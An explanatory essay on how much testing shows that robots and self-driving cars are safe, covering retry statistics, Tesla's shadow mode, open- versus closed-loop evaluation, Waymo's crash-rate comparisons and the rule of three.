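Here *q* is a share of all attempts, not of failed attempts as in the similar formula near the beginning. In the table, *p* is 0.8, and the last column is *p*/*q*, the average number of tasks the robot completes before its first irrecoverable failure.

| Chance *q* of an irrecoverable failure per attempt | Eventual success, one task | Eventual success, ten tasks in a row | Tasks completed before an irrecoverable failure |
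|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 99% | 800 |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 88% | 80 |
| 0.05 | 94% | 55% | 16 |

Only the ratio of *q* to *p* matters, so halving *p* does as much harm as doubling *q*. A clumsy robot will eventually finish every job if it never breaks anything, but even a skilful robot will not get through many days of housework if it breaks something in one of every twenty attempts.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that *p* and *q* stay constant, which often isn't true. A failed attempt may make the next one harder, for instance if it pushes the cup towards the back of the shelf. Suppose that the chance of success starts at 0.8 and halves with every failure, and that no attempt ever breaks anything. With constant *p*, the formula would give eventual success a probability of 1. With the halving, the robot succeeds in about 92 percent of cases, and 88 of those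 92 percentage points come from the first two attempts. After two failures it would do better to look from another angle or call somebody than to repeat the same attempt. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* gives an example of a sensible retry, in which a robot misses a cup because the handle hid the grasping point, looks at the cup from another side and chooses a different grasp.

An average success rate can also hide tasks that the robot cannot do at all. *RoboChallenge* (2025) tested the model π0.5 on real robots and found an average success rate of 43.7 percent. If that were the chance of success on every task, at least one of eight independent attempts would succeed about 99 percent of the time. But the model stacked bowls successfully in every trial and never made a vegetarian sandwich. Retries would improve the result on tasks between these extremes, such as opening a drawer, which succeeded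 in 40 percent of trials, but they would not help with the sandwich unless something changed between attempts.

Finally, the robot must detect its own failures. In the three eggplant trials that failed for Zhou and colleagues, the system wrongly recorded a success, and the reset failed too. HALTER correctly judged whether its reset had worked in 91 percent of trials. If a robot with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.001 overlooks 9 percent of the failures it could have retried, its rate of eventual success falls from 99.9 to 97.7 percent. Most of the remaining failures would be harmless in themselves, but nobody would correct them because the robot would report that the job was done.

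### Missed grasps, spills and heirlooms

Household and factory errors fall into three groups, depending on what has to happen before work can continue.

| What is possible afterwards | At home | In a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A missed grasp, a badly folded towel, a cup on the wrong shelf | A pin that misses its hole, a box placed askew |
| Repair at a cost | Spilled milk, an ordinary broken glass, a scratched door | A bent pin, a label stuck on crooked, a stopped production line |
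| Neither | A broken heirloom, a permanent injury | A crushed finger, the destruction of a unique prototype |

The same pouring movement can produce any of these results, depending on where the hot water lands. Delay can also move an error down the table. A spill on the kitchen floor takes a minute to wipe up if the robot notices it, but someone may slip and break a hip if it doesn't.

For losses that money can make good, the formula gives a rule for when to try. Let *V* be the value of completing the task and *L* the cost of an irrecoverable failure. Ignoring the time that attempts take, an attempt is worthwhile if

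*pV* > *qL*

With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.05, an attempt is worthwhile only if the possible loss is at most 16 times the value of the task. With *q* = 0.001, the limit is 800 times. As long as *p* and *q* don't change, a robot that was right to try once is right to try again. A failure that has made the scene worse changes whether the robot should try again, and learning that the glass is an antique may too, because it raises the possible loss.

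A robot shouldn't use this calculation to decide whether to risk injuring someone. The person who is hurt may not be the one who wanted the task done, and no number of fetched cups makes up for a crushed finger. A robot that has touched somebody unexpectedly should not retry the movement, even if its estimate of *q* is very low, because the contact is evidence that the estimate was wrong.

*When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise when an agent is already in an irreversible state, so that the agent can ask for help. This saves time when a block has fallen off the table, but it doesn't protect an heirloom that breaks when dropped, because the robot would have to ask for help before lifting it.

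### The cost of practice, and the tasks that laboratories choose

Physical practice takes a lot of human time even when nothing breaks. Zhou and colleagues cite one comparison of robot models that took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human work. Their own stations take one to three hours of human effort to set up for a new task, and then save more than 99 percent of the supervision time. HALTER takes 121 seconds per trial, compared with 53 for manual resets, but it cut the operator's time for 100 trials from 88 minutes to 24.

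Simulation takes even less time and labor. *AutoRSR* (2026) describes a system that turns scans of a real scene and a few demonstrations into simulated training data. The system generated 1,000 training episodes in at most about half the time people needed to record 150 by controlling a robot remotely, and hardly anyone had to be present.

Practice costs more when each attempt uses up materials. *π∗0.6* (2025) reports training a vision-language-action model from its own experience of folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes in a factory. A robot can unfold a shirt and start again as many times as needed, but each espresso uses fresh coffee, and a misplaced label may spoil a box. These costs are small and predictable, so a company can decide in advance how many failures to pay for.

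A budget of this kind doesn't work for injuries or broken heirlooms, which limits what the laboratory results can show. An automatic reset works only if failed attempts rarely break anything, so researchers choose objects that survive being dropped, such as a plastic eggplant. They also fix the arm to a table, restrict its movements and keep people out of its way. These choices keep *q* low from the start, so the experiments mainly measure *p* and the quality of the resets. Even 10,000 successful attempts at opening a drawer would provide no evidence about how often the robot would drop a porcelain bowl or trap a child's fingers in that drawer.

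Robots are also easier to rescue in a laboratory, where somebody who knows the set-up can put the eggplant back in a minute. A robot that gets stuck in the home of a frail person living alone may have nobody to help it. Zhou and colleagues say that resetting a whole room, recognising success when part of the scene is hidden and operating safely remain open problems for mobile robots.

The experiments still show that robots can retry some tasks. Developers can reasonably let a robot experiment unsupervised with sorting, folding and many kinds of assembly, provided that it checks its results and stops after a few failures. Skills learned this way can carry over to fragile objects, since a robot with a better grasp also drops fewer glasses. But developers need to measure separately whether it drops few enough. They need breakable substitutes, force sensors or instrumented dummies for this, because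 they cannot test the robot on the things they want to protect.

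## Tesla's shadow mode: testing on live data without acting

Software teams can test a program on copies of the things they want to protect. In a staging environment, a new billing program can charge ten thousand copied customer accounts. An engineer can then check the database for double charges and restore the copy for another try. The team sees both what the program did and what happened as a result.

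Nobody has an equally faithful copy of a city's traffic, so shadow mode uses real traffic instead. A new driving system, the *candidate*, runs on live sensor data in a car that a person or an older system is driving. It calculates what it would do, but its commands never reach the steering or the brakes, so it cannot hurt anyone. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) credits Tesla as the first company to explicitly propose using this method to select data on mass-produced cars.

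### What Tesla has documented

When Tesla announced shadow mode in October 2016, the company presented it as a test of driving decisions. According to Teslarati, new cars would log each time Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, would have acted, and compare that action with what the driver did. The statistics would help persuade regulators that the system was safer than a human driver.

Tesla made more restrained claims in its letters to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In the letter for 2017, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla wrote that it runs features in the background "without actuating vehicle controls" and compares them with Autopilot and with "how drivers actually drive". In the letter for 2018, quoted in Electrek's *Tesla reports no autonomous miles in California again*, Tesla added data collection as a second use, writing that it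 "may" run features in the background or collect data on road situations that it is targeting for training. In both years, Tesla reported no autonomous test driving on California's public roads. The quoted passages contain no results, such as how often a candidate feature's output differed from the driver's actions.

A Tesla patent, *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), describes the second use in detail. The company filed it in 2019, when the named inventor, Andrej Karpathy, was its head of AI. Suppose the cars' neural network has trouble with tunnel exits. Engineers train a small *trigger classifier* on perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples and send it to the cars over the air. The classifier uses the output of an intermediate layer of the network already running in the car to score how likely each image is to show a tunnel exit. If the score exceeds a threshold,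 the car uploads the image with data such as location, time of day, speed, steering and braking. Engineers can add conditions, such as requiring that the driver has recently switched off an automated feature or limiting each car to one example every 30 minutes. People label the uploads, and Tesla trains a new network on them.

A patent doesn't prove that Tesla's cars work this way, but other accounts are consistent with the design. Electrek's *Tesla deploys new computer vision capability as it increases Autopilot data-gathering effort* (2017) described new vision functions running in the background, based on data that an independent hacker had extracted from his car. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) reports that Karpathy explained at a Tesla event how engineers find the network's inaccuracies, train on them and then run the system in shadow mode. The newsletter Dynamically Typed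 summarises a 2021 talk in which he said that the data for one release had gone through this loop seven times. The final dataset held a million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects.

The public record is therefore good evidence that Tesla used its fleet to improve what the cars recognise, but much weaker evidence that it used the fleet to test what the cars would do, because the patented procedure can run without any candidate system proposing an action.

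Some of Tesla's statements also overstate what shadow mode does. In 2019 Elon Musk said the network watches and learns whether Autopilot is on or off, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). In the patent, the car only selects and sends examples, and the learning happens elsewhere. Tesla had delivered 9.7 million vehicles by mid-2026, but fleet size doesn't measure the amount of testing, because a car tests a candidate only while running it. Regulators have objected to Tesla's language before. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* announces a ruling that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021) reports a similar gap between Musk's statements and those of his engineers.

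### From sensor data to a reviewed disagreement

Other developers also run software passively. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a measurement mode in which the sensors and computers run while electronics separate them from every actuator. The developers call this way of running the software "ghost mode". A hardware separation is safer than a software rule against acting, since a bug could break the rule. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) gives "silent testing" as another name for shadow mode. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) cites a 2022 patent application on shadow mode and a study that applied it to adaptive cruise control.

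In a full test of driving decisions, the candidate receives the same camera images as the system in use. It proposes an action, such as braking at 4 m/s², and the computer logs the proposal with a time stamp. The software compares the log with what the driver did and uploads the cases that differ by more than a set amount. Engineers review these cases, retrain the candidate and run the new version in shadow mode.

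Reviewers need judgement because a disagreement is not always an error. If the candidate would have passed a parked van on the left and the driver waited behind it, both choices may have been fine. *Arguing Machines* (2017) used disagreement between two driving systems to estimate how likely a transfer of control was. It treated every such transfer as a case the human handled better, although people also take over for other reasons, such as an upcoming exit. Reviewers also never see cases where the candidate and the driver made the same mistake, because nothing triggers an upload.

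### The outcome that nobody sees

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with another car 20 metres behind it and a van waiting in a side road. When the van edges forward, the candidate software proposes braking at 4 m/s². The driver carries on, then brakes equally hard two seconds later, when the van pulls out, and nobody is hurt. An engineer reviewing the recording might credit the candidate with detecting the danger first.

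But if the candidate had been in control, the driver behind would have had to react to an earlier stop. In the table, she is assumed to brake at 6 m/s² once she reacts.

| Reaction time of the driver behind | Result if the candidate had braked |
|---|---|
| 1 s | The gap shrinks to 14 m |
| 1.5 s | The gap shrinks to 6.5 m |
| 2 s | She hits the car at a relative speed of 4 m/s |
| 2.5 s | She hits the car at a relative speed of 8.4 m/s |

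The recording does not show which row applies. It may show that she reacted within a second to the later braking, but by then she could see the van as well. Two seconds earlier she may have been looking in her mirror. The van's driver might also have behaved differently, perhaps taking the slowing car as a signal to pull out.

The gap in the evidence grows over time. After two seconds of braking, the candidate's car would have been 8 metres behind its recorded position and travelling at 12 metres per second instead of 20. But the next camera image still comes from the car that didn't brake, so the candidate's next proposal responds to a situation it would not have been in.

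A recording therefore shows the outcome of the driver's action, and shows the outcome of the candidate software's action only where the two match. Recording more miles does not solve this alone, because every recording lacks the outcomes of actions the driver didn't take. A large fleet does record similar scenes in which other drivers braked early, which helps somewhat, but those drivers may have braked early because nobody was close behind them.

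Software agents have the same problem whenever someone would have responded to their actions. A customer-service agent in shadow mode can draft a reply, but nobody knows what the customer would have written back. In *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, Wang and colleagues warn testers who replay recorded human decisions not to infer responses that nobody observed.

### What passive running measures well

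Shadow mode can reveal some errors without giving the candidate model control of the car. If the model mistakes a cyclist for a signpost, images from a few seconds later, when the cyclist is closer, will usually reveal the mistake. Running the model on live data also shows whether it would have responded in time, which can't be tested in a simulator that pauses while the model computes.

False alarms are the easiest errors to judge. If the candidate software signals an emergency stop and the driver continues without incident, the recording shows what happened without the stop. If 100,000 cars each drove 30 miles a day and the candidate signaled a needless emergency stop once every 100,000 miles, the fleet would record about 30 such signals a day, and no passenger would feel any of them. Missed hazards are harder to judge. If the driver brakes and the candidate would not have, an engineer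 can use physics to predict the car's own path for a second or so, but has to guess whether the other road user would have moved out of the way.

A fleet can also count how often unusual scenes occur, such as a tyre on the road or a bicycle on the front of a bus. Each car has to do its own counting, because under a limit of one upload every half hour, a car that passed ten tunnel exits in that time would report only one. The scenes also come from human driving. An interviewee in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) pointed out that a crash caused by drunkenness or by driving at 200 km/h may be irrelevant to a system that obeys the speed limit. An automated car may also get into trouble that people avoid. Cruise's software selected a pull-over manoeuvre only after a collision, so shadow mode could have exposed that response only if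 a human driver had hit a pedestrian in much the same way while the software was running.

### Small errors that grow with the length of the task

Engineers train many driving systems and robots to imitate an expert by predicting what the expert did in each recorded situation. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a bound on how much worse than the expert such an imitator can do. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the imitator errs at a step with probability *ε* in the situations that the expert encounters. The expected number of steps that go wrong can then exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²*ε*.

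A simplified version of the argument shows where the square comes from. In the worst case, the first error takes the imitator into situations missing from its training data, and it never recovers. An error at the first step spoils all *T* steps, an error at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected cost is then at most

*ε*(*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2

With *ε* = 0.001, this gives about 5 spoiled steps in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the number. If each error spoiled only its own step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

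This is an upper bound, and a system that can recover does much better. If the imitator gets back on course within *k* steps of any error, it spoils at most about *εTk* steps on average, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. With *k* = 5, that is 0.5 spoiled steps in a 100-step task and 1 in a 200-step task. Whether small errors stay small depends on whether the system can undo or correct them. Shadow mode can estimate *ε* but provides almost no information about *k*, because the human driver's next movement always puts the candidate back on an expert's path.

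The survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* describes the remedy as training that exposes a system to the consequences of its own actions. For systems that turn camera images directly into driving, this requires expensive simulated images. *LaWanle* (2026) uses two such methods. In DAgger, the system acts and an expert labels what it should have done in the situations it reached. The other method uses demonstrations of how to recover from a disturbed position. Ordinary shadow mode doesn't produce either kind of data.

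### Scores on logged data and performance in control

Researchers call a test *open-loop* if the system's actions do not affect what it sees next, and *closed-loop* if they do. Shadow mode is an open-loop test on live data. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores from both kinds of test, with the closed-loop scores coming from simulated driving.

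The traditional open-loop score is the distance between the path a system proposes and the path the human took. Across seven systems, it had no significant correlation with driving performance. The system with the smallest error, 0.73, had the second-worst driving score, 37.7 out of 100, while the system with the best driving score, 65.9, had an error of 0.92. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier demonstration that a small network can get a top open-loop score from the car's speed and acceleration alone. This is possible because a car usually keeps moving the way it was already moving.

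Newer open-loop scores check whether the proposed path would hit anything, leave the road or make progress. Across eight systems, one such score gave almost the same ranking as the driving test (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Its progress component had a correlation of 0.83 with driving performance, but its collision-avoidance component had only 0.45, partly because all eight systems scored close to the maximum for avoiding collisions. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision score, came third on logged data and fifth when it was driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly, but this is uncertain because the scoring rules behind that comparison count slow driving separately.

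The sample was only eight systems and the driving was simulated, but the results suggest that a well-chosen score on logged data can help a developer discard poor candidates. Such a score may work best for comparing versions of the same design, since Waymo researchers found a regular relationship between the two kinds of result within one family of models, but not across different designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one score on real logs with one closed-loop test in which other road users react. This combination is needed more for dangerous events, because *LaWanle* reviews tests in which strong results on logged data did not carry over to them.

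### A robot arm in shadow mode

Shadow mode is cheap for Tesla because its customers drive their cars anyway. To run a foundation model passively on a household robot, a developer has to pay a *teleoperator*, a person who controls the robot remotely, to do the task. A factory may be able to do this more cheaply by running the model alongside a conventional program that already controls the arm. If a person does the job by hand, the cameras show a human hand rather than the robot's gripper, so the developer can compare little more than the model's and the person's choices of which object to pick up and where to put it.

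With a teleoperator, the developer can check whether the model recognises the glass, chooses a sensible place to hold it and notices when the task is finished. Contact is another matter, because the forces in the recording come from the teleoperator's actions. Suppose that a glass weighs 0.3 kg, that the teleoperator squeezes it with 8 newtons and that the model would have used 3. Two opposing fingers hold an object of mass *m* if

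2*μN* ≥ *mg*

where *N* is the force of each finger, *μ* the friction between finger and glass, and *g* the acceleration of gravity. With *μ* at 0.5, the glass needs 2.9 newtons and the model's grip would have held. With *μ* at 0.4, perhaps because the glass is wet, it needs 3.7 newtons and would have slipped. The recording looks the same either way, since 8 newtons is enough in both cases.

Much of the difficulty of handling objects comes from touching them. Driving a car also changes its surroundings, but for most of a trip the car touches only the road. Running the software passively is therefore a weaker test for an arm that handles glasses than for a car on a motorway, and the arm's developer has to let it act on cheap objects sooner.

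### Steps between passive running and acting alone

Developers can give a candidate control gradually. Each step in the table reveals outcomes that the previous step doesn't, but leaves something else unknown.

| Step | Who controls the real machine | How others respond to the candidate | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | A driver or an older system | Not at all | What would have followed |
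| Simulation that continues from a recorded scene | Nobody | As the simulator predicts | Whether real people and objects would respond that way |
| Supervised operation | The candidate, until a person takes over | For real | What would have happened without the takeover |
| Unsupervised operation in a restricted area | The candidate | For real | How it would cope elsewhere |

**Simulation from recorded scenes** lets the candidate's action take effect without risk. Waymo automatically simulates millions of miles with each release candidate, according to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022). In its closed-loop version, the simulation starts at one moment of a recording and continues with simulated data. Some simulators let the tested car move freely but keep everybody else on their recorded paths. *DriveE2E* (2025) does this and lists the lack of reaction as a limitation.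 In the example with the van, the car behind would hold its recorded speed and hit the braking car about 3.2 seconds after the candidate began to brake, even if the real driver would have stopped in time. Simulated drivers who react avoid such false collisions, but the result then depends on how well they imitate people. The simulated images are also limited, because artists and engineers build most simulated worlds by hand, which reduces their realism and variety, according to *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

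**Supervised operation** has real consequences, but a person stands ready to prevent the worst ones. Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's case for European approval of FSD (Supervised), relies on it. FSD (Supervised) drives the car while the driver watches. The studies cited as overall safety evidence all cover cars under the system's control, including nearly 2 billion miles driven in 2025 and 793,000 miles driven by Tesla's own test fleet in Europe. In 2016, the company had in mind a different kind of evidence, statistics from shadow mode.

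These results measure the system and its supervisor together. If the driver grabs the wheel, nobody learns whether the car would have corrected itself, so the outcome is again unknown when it matters most. Tesla also acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or scene complexity, and that drivers may choose to use the system in easier conditions. Engineers can replay each takeover in simulation to estimate what would have happened, but the estimate depends on the simulator's accuracy.

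**Restricted areas and speeds** reduce the harm from the remaining errors. EDGAR's developers cap the car's speed, acceleration and steering rate on public roads, where a safety driver can override it, and lift some of those limits only on test grounds. A robot arm could similarly start with plastic cups behind a barrier and move on to glass once its grip has proved reliable. Even with its fleet, Tesla is moving slowly toward driving without a supervisor. On a 2026 earnings call transcribed by Equibles, the company described "rigorous validation" as the limiting factor in expanding its robotaxi service.

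## Waymo's mileage: how much operation shows that serious failures are rare

A company has to count injuries in real operation to learn how often a machine will seriously hurt somebody once it acts alone, because shadow mode and supervised driving don't show this. So it needs to know how much operation without a serious injury is enough to show that such injuries are rare. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published the most extensive record of driverless operation, so its mileage is the best available test of what counting injuries can show.

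### The rule of three

Suppose that serious failures happen independently of each other, at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance of seeing none in *n* hours is

*e*^(−*λn*)

If a given rate would produce a clean record less than 5 percent of the time, a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5 percent:

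*e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05, so *λ* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 hours without an injury, a robot's owner can claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one injury per 1,000 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 hours is too short a record to show that. The 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

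### From 275 million miles to Waymo's record

*Driving to safety*, by the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied this reasoning to self-driving cars before any company ran a driverless taxi service. US traffic then killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. They calculated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers needed other ways of showing safety, and that regulations would have to adapt as evidence came in.

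Waymo has since driven almost that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that at about 50,000 paid rides a week, the company's pace at the time, it might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average US driver. The fleet has grown since then, so it can cover the same mileage in less time.

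Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same counties, giving more weight to areas where its cars drive most. The counts in the table are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals show how much chance alone could change each reduction if the human rate were known exactly.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
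|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Even the smallest count is convincing, because three crashes are far fewer than 58. The evidence is more limited for single cities. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in three of them, so the rule of three applies.

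| Area | Miles driven | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's clean record in Los Angeles shows that it has a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers. Its clean record in Atlanta is too short to show this, because human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet with their crash rate would have a 15 percent chance of having none.

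These are Waymo's own figures, although its researchers described the method in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). An independent comparison by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found 68 percent fewer crashes that people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

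The IIHS result varied by city. The overall reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate. The researchers also had to judge from written reports which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they relied on mileage data that Waymo supplies voluntarily. No other company supplies its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

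Two other kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in that study Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. The reductions were almost as large when the comparison was with recent cars that have modern driver assistance. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. This method cannot measure how often driverless cars crash, but it shows that intersection collisions and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of their crashes, which fits Waymo's finding that those types fell most.

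### Objections to the human benchmark

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that the validity of comparing crashes per mile also depends on how researchers build the benchmark and on where and under what conditions the cars drive. In January 2026, the journalist David Zipper collected the main objections in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. He quotes Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity centre for transport technology. Liu said that comparing Waymo with human driving in general is unfair because Waymo mostly drives on urban streets with limits of 35 mph or less.

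That is a good objection to comparisons with the national average, but Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways and uses local crash rates. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* adds that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average. Waymo still cannot adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages, and neither side of the comparison includes much snow.

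Koopman told Zipper that Waymo drives about half of its California mileage without passengers, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash. Airbags open even in an empty Waymo, so airbag crashes provide a check on this effect. The reduction in airbag crashes is the same as the reduction in injury crashes, so empty seats probably explain little of the reduction in injury crashes.

The human figures also need a correction for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The counts of airbag and serious-injury crashes have no such correction, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

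Remote staff are harder to assess. The engineer Missy Cummings argues that a company cannot claim its cars are safe without disclosing how much human help they receive. Waymo replies that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, found that its remote assistance follows industry practice. The amount of help matters little for the past record, because the crash rate already reflects it. But the rate may not hold in the future if the fleet grows faster than the remote staff, or if many cars need help at once, as happened during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025.

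The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Comparing Waymo with it therefore tests whether replacing the average driver with Waymo reduces crashes, which is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit the service. It doesn't establish that Waymo is safer than a sober and attentive driver. Waymo says it cannot make that comparison for crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

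### What the mileage says about deaths

Zipper cites a simple calculation by the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman. By the time Waymo had driven 127 million miles, its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, or one per 64 million miles, while US traffic kills one person per 80 million miles. The Argument objects that the first figure counts cars involved in fatal crashes and the second counts deaths, so a two-car crash that kills one person would count twice by the first method and once by the second. Counted by the first method, US drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles.

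On that basis, human drivers would have been involved in about 4.8 fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, compared with Waymo's two. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 14 percent of the time, so the difference could be luck. Waymo would have needed about 350 million miles with only two such crashes to show a rate below the human one. The comparison is also crude because the human figure includes highways.

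A third death followed in August 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* reports that Waymo was not considered at fault in any of the three fatal collisions.

Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone, and Koopman estimates that this would take about 2 billion miles. The Argument replies that a fleet with far fewer serious injuries very probably causes fewer deaths too. Inferring deaths from injuries in this way is reasonable, and rests on stronger evidence than officials often have, but the inference would fail if Waymo's few severe crashes were unusually deadly.

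### Three million hours for a household robot

For a general-purpose robot, hours of operation are a better measure than miles. To show that its robots seriously injure someone less than once per million hours, a developer would need 3 million hours without such an injury, by the rule of three. One robot running continuously would take 342 years, but 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would take about six months.

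One serious injury per million hours is not an especially strict target. If a million homes each ran a robot for 16 hours a day, it would allow 16 serious injuries a day. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about three serious-injury crashes per million hours, assuming an average speed of 15 mph.

The trial is also harder to pass than its length suggests. A robot that exactly met the target of one injury per million hours would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through 3 million hours without an injury. A robot ten times safer would have a 74 percent chance. A dangerous robot would fail quickly, since at ten injuries per million hours the first would come after about six days on average.

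No humanoid company has published a comparable record. Even if the 65,000 hours that Agility reports included no serious injuries, the upper bound on their rate would be 46 per million hours. Much of that work also took place behind barriers.

Developers usually report task success rates instead. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that a control model trained on the pooled experience of 96 robots succeeded in 118 of 120 phone-packaging trials on two other robots. This is good evidence that the model fails at this task less than about 5 percent of the time. But if we assume that each trial took a minute, the test lasted only two hours. Even if no one was injured, a test that short could only rule out rates above 1.5 injuries per hour.

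More trials would not fix this, because a success rate does not measure how harmful the failures are. Suppose two robots each complete 30 household tasks an hour with 99 percent success. In a million hours, each fails 300,000 times. One may fail by folding towels badly, while the other occasionally drops a pan of hot oil. To meet the target, no more than one failure in 300,000 may seriously injure someone, and the success rate does not measure that share. A robot can also injure someone during a task that counts as a success, for instance by knocking over a toddler on the way to delivering a cup.

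### When old evidence stops applying

The formula assumes a constant rate, so it applies only while the robot and its circumstances stay much the same, but software changes often. Liu doubts that it makes sense to pool the records of versions 1.0 to 3.0, and Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replies that every major update goes through testing and a readiness review, and that splitting the mileage by version would leave too few miles for each to draw firm conclusions.

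The pooled record is the right evidence of how safe the service has been, but the safety of next week's release depends partly on how much has changed. If a robot company released a major update every six weeks and restarted its count of hours each time, its 1,000 robots would accumulate 672,000 hours per version. Even with no injuries, the company could show only that the rate was below about 4.5 injuries per million hours. Showing a rate below one per million within six weeks would take about 4,500 robots. Fixes for rare faults are even harder to confirm. Cruise estimated that a crash like its dragging accident would recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles, so confirming a fix on the road would take 30 million to 300 million miles.

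Changes to a robot's body and surroundings can matter as much as new software. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested robot control models in simulation while varying the hardware and its setup. Two changes that an engineer might have expected to be minor had very different effects. At the third level of severity, success across eight models was 45 percent with the camera moved to a new position, but 89 percent with the wrist camera's mounting changed.

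Household tasks show a similar effect. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), also a simulated test, a model succeeded in 59 of 80 episodes. When the camera was turned, the model failed in 21 of those 59 but succeeded in 6 that it had failed before. Turning the camera even further did slightly less harm, so the size of a change does not reliably predict its effect.

Real robots have the same weakness. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested robot arms with cameras in positions not used in training. A conventionally trained model completed a task with a headphone stand in 5 of 30 attempts. A model trained with a new method completed it in 14 of 30, and completed a task with a laptop lid in all 30 attempts.

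These experiments measured whether robots completed tasks, and a robot that misses the headphone stand may hurt nobody. But they show why a developer can't assume that hours of operation in one home count fully as evidence about another. Conditions can change even when the software stays the same, for example when a cleaner moves a lamp or a repairer remounts a camera slightly off-centre. A thousand robots in identical warehouses therefore provide much less evidence about homes than their total hours suggest.

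### The limits that Butler and Finelli, and Littlewood and Strigini, described in 1993

In 1993, NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined whether testing could demonstrate the reliability expected of flight-control software, at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They concluded that no practical amount of testing could. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or 342 years with 1,000 copies running continuously. The target of one failure per million hours is a thousand times looser, so a large robot fleet could run enough hours to demonstrate it.

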